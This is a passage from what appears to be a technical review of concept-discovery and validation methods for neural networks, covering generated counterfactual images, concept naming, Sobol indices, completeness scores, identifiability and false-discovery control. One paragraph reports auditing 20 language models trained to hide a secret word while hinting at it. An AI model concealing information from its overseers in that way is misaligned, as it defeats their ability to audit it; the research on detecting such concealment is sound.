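The third classifier detected smiles in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. The researchers biased its training set so that everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe, and nobody else had either feature. One of DISSECT's series turned the hair blond and the other added a fringe.

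The closest competitor was Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration (EPE), on which DISSECT builds. EPE produces only one series, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues extended it to produce several. They then trained a separate network to identify which concept had changed between two images. It recognised the following shares of the changes:

| Dataset | Extended EPE | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 30% | 100% |
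| SynthDerm | 1% | 75% |
| CelebA | 15% | 96% |

Both methods made realistic images that moved the classifier's output by roughly the requested amount, so the disentangler seems to account for the difference. But distinct concepts alone are not enough. On 3D Shapes, an older type of generator designed to separate factors also scored 100% for distinctness, but its changes never made the classifier accept an image.

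Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that DISSECT did best in every category on SynthDerm, but in their own figures its output changed about three times as much as EPE's when they added slight noise to the input. Two of the tests were also favourable because they used exactly as many series as there were planted concepts, which a user wouldn't normally know. The researchers did no study with people and warn that the method doesn't guarantee meaningful concepts.

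### Diffusion models and the generator's habits

Recent work often uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Unlike DISSECT, some of these methods can illustrate a concept that another method has found. For *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce an image from a classifier's last grid of activations. To explain a concept, they reduce its contribution to the activations to 25%, then generate one image from the original activations and one from the altered activations. Both images start from the same random noise, so differences between them should come from the concept. They repeat this to get five pairs and show the median difference as a map.

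For photographs of indigo buntings, this method gave much finer maps than enlarging the coarse grid of activations. The three concepts corresponded to sky, the bird's head and breast, and branches. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because amplified activations fall outside the range the diffusion model was trained on. Each classifier and layer needs its own generator, which took two graphics cards about two days to train.

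*Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) presents a method that searches for new concepts. It starts with 20 text prompts for a class and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce two groups of pictures from a chosen prompt. It then computes a TCAV score for each group and adjusts the generator to produce pictures more like those in the higher-scoring group. For a classifier that detected blond hair, the prompt "male face" gradually produced men with long blond hair, which suggests that the classifier responded to length as well as colour.

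Taparia and colleagues also surveyed laypeople and experts, who saw a generated concept beside one extracted from real images. The two concepts had similar TCAV scores. Laypeople failed to recognise the generated concept as important 92% of the time, and experts 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that generation reveals concepts people wouldn't think of, but it could also mean that some of the pictures have little to do with the class. A search for high TCAV scores will also find images that score highly for the wrong reasons, such as a concept vector that partly represents something else. In a separate study, 18 of 19 engineers said the explanations helped them understand the network, but they had no other kind of explanation to compare them with.

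Other methods control the generator through language. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the resulting pictures strongly activate chosen units of a classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) takes a hierarchy of attributes from a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, and uses a diffusion model to show how each attribute affects the classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off and watch the image change. But it builds the classifier into the diffusion model, so the images explain that combined model and not a classifier already in use.

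The main danger of generated images is that they may reflect what the generator usually produces. If a generator has mostly produced cows standing on grass, strengthening "cow" may add grass even when grass doesn't affect the classifier's output. The picture would look natural, so the user would have no reason to doubt it.

Gu and colleagues measured how often something goes wrong. They change the amount $z_j$ of one concept in the activation $a$ of an image patch, by a factor $\gamma$:

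$$a'=a+(\gamma-1)\,z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the concept vector, so $\gamma=0$ removes the concept and $\gamma=2$ doubles it. A decoder then turns the altered activations into an image. When the researchers ran these images through the original network again, the concept had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. For concepts that describe the whole image, which they changed through combinations of patch concepts, it did so 87% of the time. Any generated image is therefore worth checking this way before trusting it.

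### Names from pictures

A name is shorter than a set of pictures and easier to search, which matters when a sparse autoencoder has thousands of vectors. The simplest approach compares the concept with words in CLIP, the model trained on images and captions. *FaCT* gives each concept the common English word whose pattern of activity in CLIP is most similar to its own. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average the representations of the image patches where a concept is strongest and match the average to a written description. They use this to find concepts inside image generators, but warn that interpreting a concept doesn't establish that the concept can control the output.

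A name based on a concept's top images can be misleading if those images are. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) showed a vision-language model the top images for one concept vector, and it described the concept as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Their alternative is to give the model a blank white picture, add the concept vector to its internal activations, and ask for a description. With this method, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries and did not mention a bird.

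Among 300 concepts on which the two approaches differed most, naming from top images mislabeled a background as an animal in 125 cases in one of the two models tested. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced this to 19. These concepts were not a random sample, so such mistakes are presumably less common overall.

Descriptions based on the blank picture did worse in a broader test, in which Ferrando and colleagues generated images from each description and checked how often those images activated the concept more than random images did. The success rate was 66% for descriptions from the blank picture, 78% for those from top images, and 83% for those from top images with the vector added. The gain from combining the two suggests that real examples and interventions provide different information.

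### Names fixed in advance

Language-anchored decomposition, a method by Akash and colleagues, starts from the names instead. It uses CLIP's scores for 25 phrases as fixed concept amounts. Each phrase has two or three words and cannot contain the class name, and a filter removes near-duplicates. To score each part of a photograph, the method draws a small red circle at one grid position at a time and has CLIP compare the marked picture with each phrase.

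The method doesn't use CLIP when it explains a new photograph. Like CRAFT, it keeps its vectors fixed and finds the combination of them that best reproduces the classifier's activations. The explanation can therefore differ from CLIP's initial output, because phrases that don't fit those activations receive little weight.

The phrases have a large effect on the vectors. When Akash and colleagues let the method learn the amounts as in ordinary NMF, the deletion score fell from 0.90 to 0.51, although the reconstructed activations still gave the same predictions. On retinal photographs, the named concepts had a deletion score of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for FACE. One concept, "drusen-like structures", lay on the yellow deposits that doctors associate with macular degeneration.

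These scores show that the vectors matter to the classifier, but not that the names are right. A vector called "maple neck" would get the same deletion score if it were called "tuning pegs". The evidence for the names is mainly example maps, and the researchers didn't ask people whether the names fit.

### A retrieval agent for text

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, name concepts in language models by looking up similar activations. Their method, HARP, uses a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. A language-model agent receives one activation without the text that produced it, and works as follows:

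1. It retrieves the texts whose activations are most similar.
2. It proposes a theme, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme, subtracts the average of contrasting ones if needed, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a concept vector $u$.
4. It removes the concept from the activation $a$, leaving $a'=a-(a\cdot u)\,u$.
5. It searches again with $a'$. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

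In one example, the agent separated an activation into concepts for song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits. For each concept, the user gets a name, a vector and the retrieved texts, and can check the name against those texts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Each method listed five concepts from the average activation of a passage, which was either a summary of a US bill or a short Wikipedia text. According to a language-model judge, HARP's concepts covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as those from the other methods.

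The comparison on the bills needs some caution because the researchers adapted HARP, but not its competitors, to the test. The first database contained few legal texts and the results were poor, so they added legal documents that didn't overlap with the test. They rightly call being able to do this an advantage of retrieval, because a trained tool would need retraining.

They also tried to uncover a secret word from each of 20 language models trained to hint at it without stating it. HARP succeeded 73% of the time with a single search, the autoencoder 51% and the oracle 80%. The paper's summary lists this kind of task among HARP's wins, but HARP won only in a second experiment, where the hidden information was the user's gender.

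Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that trained tools mostly compress their training data and add little insight beyond it. Their results make that plausible for these tasks, although better tools might do more. HARP can isolate a concept only if it corresponds to a direction or a small set of directions, and each explanation requires several calls to a language model.

### Which description works best?

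Gu and colleagues compared all three kinds of description on the same concepts. They selected pairs of images that were similar overall but contained very different amounts of a concept. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, received a description and had to choose the image with more of the concept. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives results for one network on photographs of birds and on ImageNet:

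| Description | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text based on top images | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and generated changes | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and images with little of the concept | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding images with little of the concept helped most, and these were the easiest addition to produce. Adding images with generated changes helped a little for birds, where the concepts are subtle, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Text did worst on birds. It also lost information in a smaller test on 200 bird concepts, where the judge's accuracy was 73% with all three kinds of image and 67% with a sentence based on them.

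People might rank the descriptions differently than a language model does, but few studies have asked them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite one in which users preferred examples to other explanations across images, audio and sensor data. In another study, pathologists worked faster with a tool that let them gradually strengthen a concept than with examples alone. The tool also helped them think more systematically about the features that matter for a diagnosis.

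## How can one check that a discovered concept is real and matters to the network?

People may recognise a cluster of tyres and agree on its name even if the network makes no use of tyres. A good description therefore leaves three questions open: whether the concept affects the network's output, whether the discovered concepts together account for the output, and whether another run of the method would find the same concepts. A set of concepts can do well on one and badly on another. For example, two runs may return sets of concepts that each fully account for the predictions but have no vector in common.

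### Removing and restoring concepts

The simplest way to find out whether a concept affects the output is to remove it (a removal test) or add it to an empty input (an insertion test), as Ghorbani and colleagues did with ACE's concepts.

Removal and insertion tests can disagree when a prediction depends on more than one concept. Suppose a network recognises a police van from either its livery or its blue lights. Adding the livery to an empty image is enough for the right answer, but removing it from a photo of a van changes nothing because the lights are still there. A removal test therefore underrates concepts that can substitute for each other. If the network instead requires both livery and lights, removing the livery is enough to make the prediction wrong, but adding it alone to an empty image has no effect, so an insertion test underrates concepts that work only in combination.

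Removing part of a photograph also leaves a hole, and the network may respond to whatever fills it. When testing MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues used an inpainting algorithm to extend the surrounding picture into the hole instead of covering it with a grey patch. They left out the insertion test because filling most of a photograph realistically would take a much better algorithm.

Removing the concept from the activation avoids the hole, because no image has to be edited. CRAFT describes each activation by its concept amounts, so Fel and colleagues can set one amount to zero, rebuild the activation from the others, and let the remaining layers compute the class score. The reliability of this test depends on the quality of the concept vectors. In the earlier example, one k-means vector for tyres contained some asphalt, so subtracting it would remove a little asphalt too. The altered activation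 may also be one that no real photograph produces.

An intervention also needs a baseline, since disabling almost any part of a network changes something. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, looked for attention heads that strengthen a concept as a transformer processes an input. They switched off the heads one by one, starting with those most closely aligned with the concept, and measured the gap between the concept's strongest 5% of scores and its middling ones. They repeated this with 64 random orders. The targeted order reduced the gap more than the random ones for 80 of 83 pairs of concept and network. The heads seem to strengthen the concept, but the experiment doesn't establish that the concept affects the network's final answer.

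### Sobol indices

TCAV uses only the sign of each effect, and Fel and colleagues also object that its gradients are noisy, especially in layers far from the output. CRAFT instead ranks concepts by how much the class score varies when their amounts vary. It multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and computes the class score $Y$ with the rest of the network, $h$:

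$$Y=h\big((Z\odot M)D\big)$$

Here $Z$ holds the concept amounts, $D$ holds the concept vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb E_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To compute it, CRAFT holds the other multipliers, $M_{\sim i}$, fixed and measures the variance of the score as $M_i$ changes. It averages this variance over many settings of the other multipliers and divides by the total variance.

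Suppose livery adds up to 3 points to the "police van" score and tyres add up to 1, so $Y=3M_1+M_2$. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 1/12. Livery contributes 9/12 to the variance of $Y$ and tyres contribute 1/12, which gives Sobol indices of 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both concepts the maximum score of 1.0. The Sobol index exaggerates the difference, however, because variance depends on the square of the effect. It also ignores direction, so a concept that lowers the score by 3 points gets the same index as one that raises it by 3.

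The index includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others. If the score requires both patterns, with $Y=M_1M_2$, each concept gets an index of 4/7. The two add up to more than 1 because each includes their shared effect. Each index is also 4/7 if either pattern is enough, with $Y=M_1+M_2-M_1M_2$, so a user who wants to know whether one concept can replace another still has to run the removal and insertion tests.

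Fel and colleagues compared ordering concepts by Sobol index with ordering them by TCAV score on more than 100,000 images. With the Sobol index, the class score fell faster as concepts were removed and rose faster as they were inserted. The same held for concepts found by PCA and two other kinds of factorisation. The comparison somewhat favours the Sobol index, because both the index and the tests shrink the same concept amounts.

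### Do the concepts account for the predictions?

A concept may matter and still be a small part of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore introduced a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. They first replace each part of an input by its concept scores, which are the dot products of its activation with the concept vectors. A function $g$ then learns to turn these scores back into an activation, and the rest of the network makes a prediction from it. If $v_C(x)$ denotes the concept scores of input $x$ for the set $C$, and $y$ is the correct class, completeness is

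$$\eta(C)=\frac{\sup_g P\big[y=\arg\max_k h_k(g(v_C(x)))\big]-a_r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_k h_k(f_l(x))\big]-a_r}$$

The first term in the numerator is the accuracy with the best possible $g$, and the first term in the denominator is the accuracy of the original network. The constant $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, so completeness is 0 when the concepts recover no more accuracy than guessing would. For example, if a network is right 90% of the time on ten equally common classes, and the concepts recover an accuracy of 74%, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8.

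Learning $g$ can take a long time, but *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* derives a shortcut for the simplest case. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) considers one concept $c(x)$ that is either present (+1) or absent (−1), and a network whose prediction $h(x)$ is also +1 or −1. The best accuracy in recovering the network's predictions from the concept is then

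$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|\mathbb E[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\big|\cdot P(c(x)=\ell)$$

Suppose half the images show tyres, and the network answers "police van" for 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The two averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85. Guessing "police van" only when the image shows tyres gives the same result, since it agrees with the network on 90% of the images with tyres and 80% of those without.

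The formula depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together, so it does not measure whether the network uses the concept. The full score has the same problem because $g$ can learn any association. If every photograph of a police van had the same watermark, and the activations recorded it, $g$ could map "watermark" to a typical police-van activation. Completeness would then be high even if the later layers did not use the watermark.

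A large enough set of vectors is also guaranteed to be complete. In a layer with 2,048 units, any 2,048 linearly independent vectors preserve the whole activation, even if they are drawn at random. A high completeness score is therefore informative only when there are few concepts. A low score is more informative, since it means that something is missing. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts for TCAV until the score is high enough.

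Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. Their method learns concept vectors for all classes at once and is designed to make the set both complete and interpretable. They tested it on artificial data with known concepts, on real images and text, and in studies with people, and concluded that the concepts it finds meet both aims.

### Dividing the credit with ConceptSHAP

Completeness belongs to a set, so Yeh and colleagues needed a way to divide it among the individual concepts. Their ConceptSHAP score uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the members of a team. It measures how much completeness rises when concept $c_i$ joins a set $S$ of other concepts, and averages this over every order in which the $m$ concepts could join:

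$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

Suppose completeness is 0.5 with concept 1 alone, 0.4 with concept 2 alone, and 0.8 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Gain from concept 1 | Gain from concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 joins first | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Concept 2 joins first | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

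The averages add up to 0.8, the completeness of the pair. Adding the separate scores would give 0.9, which counts 0.1 of overlapping information twice. Removing each concept from the pair would give losses of 0.4 and 0.3, which total only 0.7 because they leave out the overlap. ConceptSHAP divides the overlap equally between the two concepts.

ConceptSHAP is particularly useful for duplicate concepts, such as ACE's separate clusters for wavy and calm ocean. If two concepts each give a completeness of 0.8 alone and still only 0.8 together, removing either one does not lower completeness, so a removal test would rate both as unimportant. ConceptSHAP gives each 0.4. But a method can make an important concept look minor by splitting it into ten near-copies, each with a tenth of the credit.

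A user can also compute the score for one class by measuring completeness only on images of that class. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows, because each subset of concepts needs its own $g$ and 25 concepts have more than 33 million subsets. The averages therefore have to be estimated from a sample of subsets.

### MCD's completeness guarantee

The contributions of MCD's concepts and a remainder add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant, so MCD needs no learned function $g$. In the police van photograph that Vielhaben and colleagues analysed, the remainder covered mainly the background and was the only part that lowered the score.

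This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It would hold just as exactly for meaningless subspaces, because the remainder absorbs whatever they miss. How much the concepts themselves explain is a separate matter, which Vielhaben and colleagues measure with their own completeness score. They split the class's weight vector $w$ into a part within the space spanned by the concepts and a perpendicular part $w^\perp$:

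$$\eta=1-\frac{\lVert w^\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

Unlike the score by Yeh and colleagues, this one is calculated directly from the network's weights, without measuring accuracy. But it describes the weight vector, not any particular prediction. For example, if a layer has two units, a weight vector of (3, 4), and one concept along the first axis, completeness is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. An image with activation (5, 1) has a class score of 15 + 4 = 19, and the concept contributes 79% of it. An image with activation (1, 5) has a score of 3 + 20 = 23, and the concept contributes 13%.

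On average, a random 200-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional layer covers about 10% of any fixed vector's squared length. MCD's subspaces covered half of the weight vector with roughly 200 dimensions, far more than random ones would.

The method's main restriction is that only linear operations can follow the chosen layer. Many image classifiers meet this requirement at their last hidden layer, but not at earlier ones. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the layers after the chosen one with a linear function around each input, but the contributions would then no longer add up exactly.

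### When several sets of concepts fit the same data

Even a complete set of concepts may be one of many that would do equally well. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats discovery as working backwards from activations to the hidden concepts that produced them. An explanation of the data consists of how often each concept occurs and a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns concepts into activations. The concepts are identifiable if only one explanation fits, apart from harmless differences such as the numbering of the concepts.

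A small example from their paper has only two possible activations, *u* and *v*, each of which occurs half the time. In one explanation, concepts *c* and *d* are equally common, *c* always produces *u*, and *d* always produces *v*. In another, concept *a* occurs three quarters of the time and *b* one quarter. Concept *a* produces *u* two thirds of the time and *v* otherwise, while *b* always produces *v*. Activation *u* still occurs half the time, because 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. But someone who observes *v* would infer *d* with certainty under the first explanation, and *a* or *b* with equal probability under the second. More data cannot show which explanation is correct, since both predict the same data.

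Only further assumptions can. The main theorem by Squires and Ravikumar reduces the problem to comparing two sets of transformations. One set, $\mathcal T(\mathcal Q)$, contains the reversible transformations after which the concepts still have a distribution that the assumptions allow. The other, $\mathcal T(\mathcal K)$, contains those after which an allowed rule can still produce the same activations. If $G$ is the set of harmless transformations, then under some technical conditions the data determine the concepts whenever

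$$\mathcal T(\mathcal Q)\cap\mathcal T(\mathcal K)\subseteq G$$

Suppose activations are weighted sums of concept vectors, and the concept amounts are independent, have equal variance and follow bell curves. After a rotation by any angle, the amounts are still independent and still follow bell curves, and a matching change to the vectors keeps the activations the same. Rotations therefore belong to both sets, and infinitely many choices of concepts fit. If at most one amount follows a bell curve, rotations generally make the amounts dependent, and only trivial changes remain. The theorem recovers this classical result.

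Sparse autoencoders instead assume that at most $s$ concepts are present in any activation. This assumption alone does not guarantee that the concepts are unique, but another classical result shows that they are, up to numbering and scale, if the dictionary's spark is also greater than $2s$. The spark is the smallest number of dictionary vectors that are linearly dependent.

The first step in the proof is to show that each activation has only one description as a combination of $s$ concepts. If two different combinations gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2s$ vectors that adds up to zero, which a spark above $2s$ rules out. The rest of the proof uses the fact that switching to another dictionary would have to turn every sparse combination into another sparse combination, which only renumbering and rescaling the concepts can do.

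In the example with tyres and asphalt, suppose the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0) for tyres, (0, 1) for asphalt and (1, 1) for a tyre on asphalt. Any two of these are independent, but all three are not, so the spark is 3. The condition therefore holds with one concept per piece, where $2s=2$, but fails with two, where $2s=4$. With two concepts, the activation (3, 1) could be three parts tyre and one part asphalt, or two parts tyre and one part tyre on asphalt.

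Ordinary autoencoder training does not enforce this condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it afterwards, but computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries. A standard lower bound on the spark is $1+1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 lowers the bound to 3, which guarantees uniqueness only if one concept is active at a time. Some similarity is unavoidable in large dictionaries. With 32,768 vectors in 512 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.044, so this bound can guarantee uniqueness for at most 11 active concepts.

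The guarantee has further conditions that real networks are unlikely to meet. Every combination of $s$ concepts must be possible in the data, but many real concepts never occur together. The dictionary must also reproduce the activations exactly, and the data must be unlimited. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem the case in which no allowed explanation fits exactly.

### New seeds and random controls

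Without a guarantee, the concepts found can vary between training runs. Squires and Ravikumar cite two 2025 studies, by Leask and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, as evidence that the same autoencoder can find very different concepts in the same data when only the random starting values for training change. A user who amplifies "the same" concept from two runs may therefore change the network's activations in two different ways. Clustering has the same problem. In CENDRe, the random starting point accounted for most of the variation in how well the concepts matched the planted patterns.

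An easy check is to retrain with several seeds, pair each vector with the most similar vector from another run, and count how many pairs point in nearly the same direction. But a stable result is not necessarily meaningful. PCA finds the same directions every time it runs on the same activations, unless some directions have equal variance. Yet when Zhang and colleagues compared PCA with NMF and k-means, people understood PCA's concepts worst.

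A stable concept may also come from the data rather than from anything the network learned. Two patches of grass have similar pixels, so even a network with random weights may give them similar activations. Running the discovery method on an untrained copy of the network would show how much structure arises this way. If "grass" appears just as clearly in the untrained copy, finding it in the trained network is little evidence that training produced it.

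Random vectors provide another control. For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues compared their attention heads with 5,000 random directions that varied in the same way as the real activations. They counted a head only if it was aligned with the concept much more closely than with the random directions, after correcting for the number of heads they searched. Every concept had at least one such head in every network, and the median was six. This control matters because a measure can give a high score for the wrong reason. Rocchi and colleagues, for instance, found that a dictionary of random vectors covered far more of the labelled directions than a trained one.

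### False discoveries

Testing every concept in a large dictionary can also produce many false positives. If someone tests 32,768 concepts that have no real link with positive film reviews, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each, about 1,600 will pass by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, a technique that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results.

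A knockoff is an artificial copy of a concept's amounts. It has the same correlations with the other concepts as the original, but it adds no information about the label. The test then works as follows:

1. A linear classifier learns to predict the label from the real concepts and their knockoffs together. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Each concept gets the score $W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the real concept and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff.
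3. The test keeps the concepts whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

A useless concept is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a target share $q$ of false discoveries, the threshold is the smallest value that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\})}\le q$$

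Enkhbayar applied the test to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than concepts, so he kept only the 512 concepts with the highest average activation. With a target of 10%, the test selected 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 concepts scored below −0.158.

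Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the concepts carry real information and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the second claim does not follow. An autoencoder's concept for Arabic text may be real and still be irrelevant to whether a film review is positive. A relevant concept can also fail the test because a similar one already supplies the same information. Since the labels describe the reviews, the test shows which concepts predict human judgements, not which ones affect the model's output.

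The 10% limit also depends on how good the knockoffs are. They are built on the assumption that concept amounts follow a joint bell curve, but a sparse autoencoder sets most amounts to zero. The limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so a particular list of 129 could contain more than 13 false discoveries. The test is still clearly better than picking concepts that look relevant, and researchers could use it with the model's own predictions instead of the human labels.

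### Comparing discovered and labelled concepts

Labelled data provide an outside check, because a good discovery method should find at least some of the concepts that people have marked. Goldberg and colleagues compared labelled and discovered concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that accepts images. They trained linear classifiers for the labelled concepts, as in TCAV, and obtained the discovered ones by grouping the activations of tokens, which for images are small patches, into 1,000 k-means clusters. They matched each labelled concept to the cluster that detected it best on a separate set of examples.

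How one reads a concept vector turned out to matter a great deal. In a collection of photographs labelled by material, only about 40% of the patches that showed a material scored higher than 98% of the patches from photographs without it. Most patches of wood, in other words, were hard to tell from patches without any. But most photographs that did contain a material had at least one patch with an extremely high score, which the researchers call a SuperActivator. They therefore judged a concept present if its highest score in an image or text passed a threshold. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed concepts and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1:

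| Dataset | Labelled, highest score | Discovered, highest score | Labelled, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.827 | 0.730 | 0.671 |
| Pascal (objects and their parts) | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.709 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.514 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.639 | 0.605 | 0.510 |

Labelled vectors were always better, but the gap was small outside COCO. Discovered clusters read by their highest score beat labelled vectors read by their average. They also beat asking the model directly whether the concept was present, which scored 0.686 on COCO and 0.286 on the essays. The essay result is based on only two concepts, counterclaims and rebuttals.

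These scores show that a suitable cluster usually exists among the 1,000. Goldberg and colleagues used labels to choose it, however, so the scores don't show that a user could find it without them. The other clusters remain unexamined. Some may be noise, and others may be patterns that the network uses but nobody had thought to label.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to recognise a missing label. They illustrate it with a traveller who knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole, both measured parallel to the Earth's surface. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But going underground shortens both distances, which makes no sense to someone without a concept of depth.

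To detect such contradictions, they compare two labelled concept vectors with each other and with a vector from a sparse autoencoder. Depth is related to both distances in the same way, while the distances are opposed to each other, so the three relationships conflict. The comparison gives more weight to directions that affect the prediction. For a labelled vector $q$ and a discovered vector $d$, it uses $q^\top\bar F d$ in place of the ordinary dot product $q^\top d$, where

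$$\bar F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^\top$$

The sum covers $n$ inputs about which a classifier is uncertain. For input *i*, $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score that the classifier converts into that probability. Over 50 simulations, the weighted measure showed significantly more conflict on a round Earth than on a flat one, where depth leaves the two distances unchanged (p = 0.005). The ordinary dot product showed no significant difference (p = 0.12). These are average differences between simulated worlds, so they don't establish that the measure could reliably diagnose a single network.

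### Are concepts useful if they are not unique?

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable concepts can still suggest good hypotheses, because researchers can check the hypotheses without the autoencoder. They cite a study by Movva and colleagues on which news headlines attract readers. An autoencoder extracted concepts from the headlines, and the researchers had a language model name the ones that predicted engagement. Once a concept has a name, such as "surprise", people or a language model can mark the headlines that express it and test whether those headlines get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found them more helpful.

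The argument works well for such claims about the world. If another seed had produced "shock" and "wonder" instead of "surprise", each would be a separate hypothesis that we could test on headlines. The test should use new headlines, because a concept chosen for predicting engagement in one collection will tend to appear predictive in that collection.

Claims about the network are harder to separate from the concept vectors. Peng and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Concepts for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model. Such an experiment can show that something in the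 activations carries the plan, but it changes the activations along particular vectors, and another run of concept discovery might divide the same information differently. The experiment could therefore support the conclusion that the model plans ahead without establishing that it uses exactly these two concepts.

Checking hypotheses can also expose only false ones, not reveal those that are missing. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender may find no gender concept in the dictionary. The network might still use gender, because the autoencoder may have spread it over several vectors or lost it in the reconstruction. Retraining the autoencoder with another seed might reveal the concept, but no number of seeds would prove that it is absent from the network. A better test is to change the gender in the applications and see whether the model's decisions change.

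## Why are these methods hard to adapt to sequential decision-making?

ACE begins by cutting up its inputs, and researchers have no equally good way to cut up an agent's trajectories. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) calls sub-division "less natural" for agents than for images, and its method encodes whole trajectories instead. The paper doesn't elaborate, but the difficulty is that behaviours in a trajectory run into each other. In a photograph of a police van, SLIC has edges to follow, and a tyre cut out of the photograph still looks like a tyre. But an agent's step to the left could belong to a retreat, a detour or a trip to fetch something, and only the steps before and after it show which.

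### Finding the borders between behaviours

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) describes dividing an unlabelled stream into reusable units of behaviour as the fundamental challenge in learning from demonstrations. The simplest method is to cut the stream after a fixed number of steps. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, point out that this can split one skill in two or put several skills in one piece. They add that "skill" has no clear definition.

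Another option is to cut wherever the actions change abruptly. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) does this for recordings of computer use. It represents each action by 15 numbers that encode properties such as its type and screen position, and cuts when two successive actions differ by more than a threshold. But when a person filling in a form clicks on a box and then types, the rule may cut between the two actions even though the task hasn't changed.

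Deng and colleagues instead cut the video where the player's behaviour becomes hard to predict. They use a network that predicts a player's next action in the video game Minecraft from the preceding video. The predictions are good while the player chops down a tree, for example, but the error jumps when the player turns to something else. The method places a border when the error exceeds its average since the last border by a set amount. They retrained two existing agents on the resulting pieces, and the average relative improvement across short tasks was 64% for one agent and 52% for the other.

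Some borders, such as those around crafting an item, aren't marked by an abrupt mouse movement, so Deng and colleagues also used the game's log of events, which an analyst won't always have. They judged the pieces by how well agents learned from them rather than by whether a person could recognise a concept in them.

### Concepts that take time

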